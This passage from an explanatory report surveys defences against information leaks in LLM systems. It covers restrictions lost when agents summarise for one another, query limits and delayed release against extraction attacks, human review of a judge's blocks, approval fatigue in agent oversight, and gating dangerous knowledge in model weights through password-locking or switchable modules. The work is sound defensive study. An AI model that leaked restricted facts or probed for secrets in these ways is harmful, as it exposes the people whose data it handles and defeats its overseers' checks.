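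Many systems have no labels and rely on a sentence such as "don't put this in the report". *Facts Without Rules* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such restrictions survive when one agent summarises a conversation for another. Its 36 scenarios, none of which involved an attacker, came from areas such as scheduling, human resources and medical administration. Each contained facts the next agent needed, a private fact it didn't need, and a restriction on sharing the private fact.

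Another model scored how well the summaries preserved each restriction, from 0 if it was missing to 1 if intact. GPT-5-mini's ordinary summaries averaged 0.95 for restrictions and 0.99 for the facts needed for the task. When summaries were limited to 25 words, its restriction score fell to 0.69, while its score for facts stayed above 0.99. DeepSeek-R1-32B's restriction score fell from 0.88 to 0.58, and its score for facts barely changed.

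The researchers then controlled what the second agent received and counted how many of its 48 outputs revealed the private fact.

| What the second agent received | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No private fact | 0 | 0 |
| Private fact with an explicit restriction | 2 | 1 |
| Private fact with "use discretion" | 44 | 38 |
| Private fact with no restriction | 48 | 37 |

The "use discretion" row includes leaks that the researchers found by hand. Their automatic detector alone found 37 and 26. By either count, the vague warning gave little protection. In a separate test, a soft but specific request not to disclose the fact reduced leaks to six for GPT-5-mini and five for DeepSeek.

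Wang and colleagues compared several remedies. When they told the agents to preserve restrictions, 20% of GPT-5-mini's outputs and 15% of DeepSeek's still contained leaks. Software that deleted the forbidden phrases removed every exact copy, but two independent reviewers agreed that at least 10 of 130 outputs still revealed the private information in other words. A structured field listing who could receive each fact worked best, reducing leaks to 0 of 48 for both models.

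The researchers took those lists from the correct answers to each scenario, but a real system would have to produce them itself. Two or three of the 48 outputs leaked when 5% of the audience labels were wrong, and 11 to 15 leaked when 30% were wrong. A program could also use the same field to remove a private fact before the next agent receives it, so that agent couldn't disclose it.

### Limiting queries and delaying release

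A limit on queries caps how much an attacker can learn. For example, after ten yes-or-no answers about the shop's random code, about 55 million possibilities would remain. Likewise, CaMeL's reruns are dangerous mainly because nothing limits their number.

The shop should count wrong guesses across all accounts, because an attacker can open new ones. But if it disables the code after too many wrong guesses, anyone can lock out the staff by guessing wrong on purpose. Requiring employees to log in before submitting a code would avoid most of this problem. A query limit, like closing a session after several blocks, works best when the operator can recognise a returning user.

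Delaying an answer slows down an attacker who needs each answer to choose the next question, though it doesn't remove any information from the answer. If the shop released one answer a day and changed its code every week, an attacker could learn at most seven bits before the code expired, leaving about 444 million possibilities. Customers wouldn't accept a day's wait from a chatbot, but delay is more practical for reports and data exports, where waiting an hour allows time for slower checks and for staff to cancel a release.

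### Human review

An operator can also ask people to check what the judge flags. In the shop example from the beginning, the judge has a false positive rate of 1% and blocks about 1,000 acceptable replies a month along with nine leaks. If each blocked reply takes two minutes to review, the work takes about 34 hours a month, or nearly four hours per leak.

In this arrangement, the reviewers check replies that the judge has already blocked, so they don't stop any more leaks. Their only benefit is releasing acceptable replies, and by then most customers have probably left the chat. If the reviewers wrongly release one blocked leak in five, the expected number of leaks that reach customers rises from 1 to 2.8 a month. The shop would do better to leave the replies blocked and give customers a way to contact staff. Review makes more sense when wrongly blocking something, such as a payment or an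 urgent medical message, would do more harm.

If people review only the cases the judge is uncertain about, they save time but miss its confident mistakes, so the shop should also have them check a random sample of the replies the judge passed.

Reviewers who see about 110 false alarms for every real leak may stop reading carefully. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls this confirmation fatigue and shows that information-flow control can reduce the number of approval requests. With the model o3-mini, an agent that asked permission for every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed. Asking only when an action broke the policy reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8.

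Their own agent, Prudentia, takes the policy into account when planning and can ask a person to approve a source instead of each action. If a harmless email from an untrusted source lists ten jobs, the person can approve the email once, and the agent then treats it as trusted. Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 24.3% for the ordinary agent. Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would approve every legitimate action and stop every attack, so their results measure how often an agent interrupts people but not how well people decide.

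### Knowledge in the model's weights

Every measure that keeps a secret away from a model requires the operator to know where the secret is. The shop can delete its code from the chatbot's instructions. But dangerous knowledge that a model learned in training is spread through its weights (its parameters) along with everything else it learned, so there is no separate file that an access check could withhold.

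Developers can train a model to hide certain knowledge unless the prompt contains a password, which is one of several approaches that *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) surveys. But the knowledge is still in the model, and its protection depends on how the model behaves. Leaving dangerous texts out of the training data is more robust, although a company that wants to serve both the public and vetted biologists would have to train two models.

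Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a way to get several versions of a model from one training run. They added a small module to the network for each restricted subject, such as virology, and trained the model so that most of what it learned about that subject went into its module. An operator could then switch off the virology module for the public and leave it on for vetted researchers, so that some of the knowledge in the weights would be available only to users who passed an access check.

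In models with up to five billion parameters, the method removed restricted knowledge about as well as filtering the data did. It did better than filtering when half of the training data had no subject labels. With the modules off, the model predicted restricted texts about as well as a normal model that had completed 60% of its training. For a model trained on filtered data, the equivalent figure was 85%. Part of the model's remaining ability to predict these texts was probably general language ability, which helps with any text.

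Roland and colleagues don't know whether the method works in frontier models or survives the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. They measured how well models predict text, not whether someone could use them to make a weapon. Some harmful knowledge may be impossible to separate from useful knowledge, because making vaccines and biological weapons requires some of the same biology.

Operators of today's large models therefore can't rely on access checks to contain dangerous knowledge. Access checks also can't stop a chatbot from inventing a damaging rumour, since the rumour doesn't exist until the chatbot writes it. Query limits can slow down someone collecting dangerous information, and people can review suspicious exchanges, but something has to pick those exchanges out of millions of ordinary ones. A judge remains one of the few tools available for these harms, along with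 training the model to refuse and probes that read its internal state.
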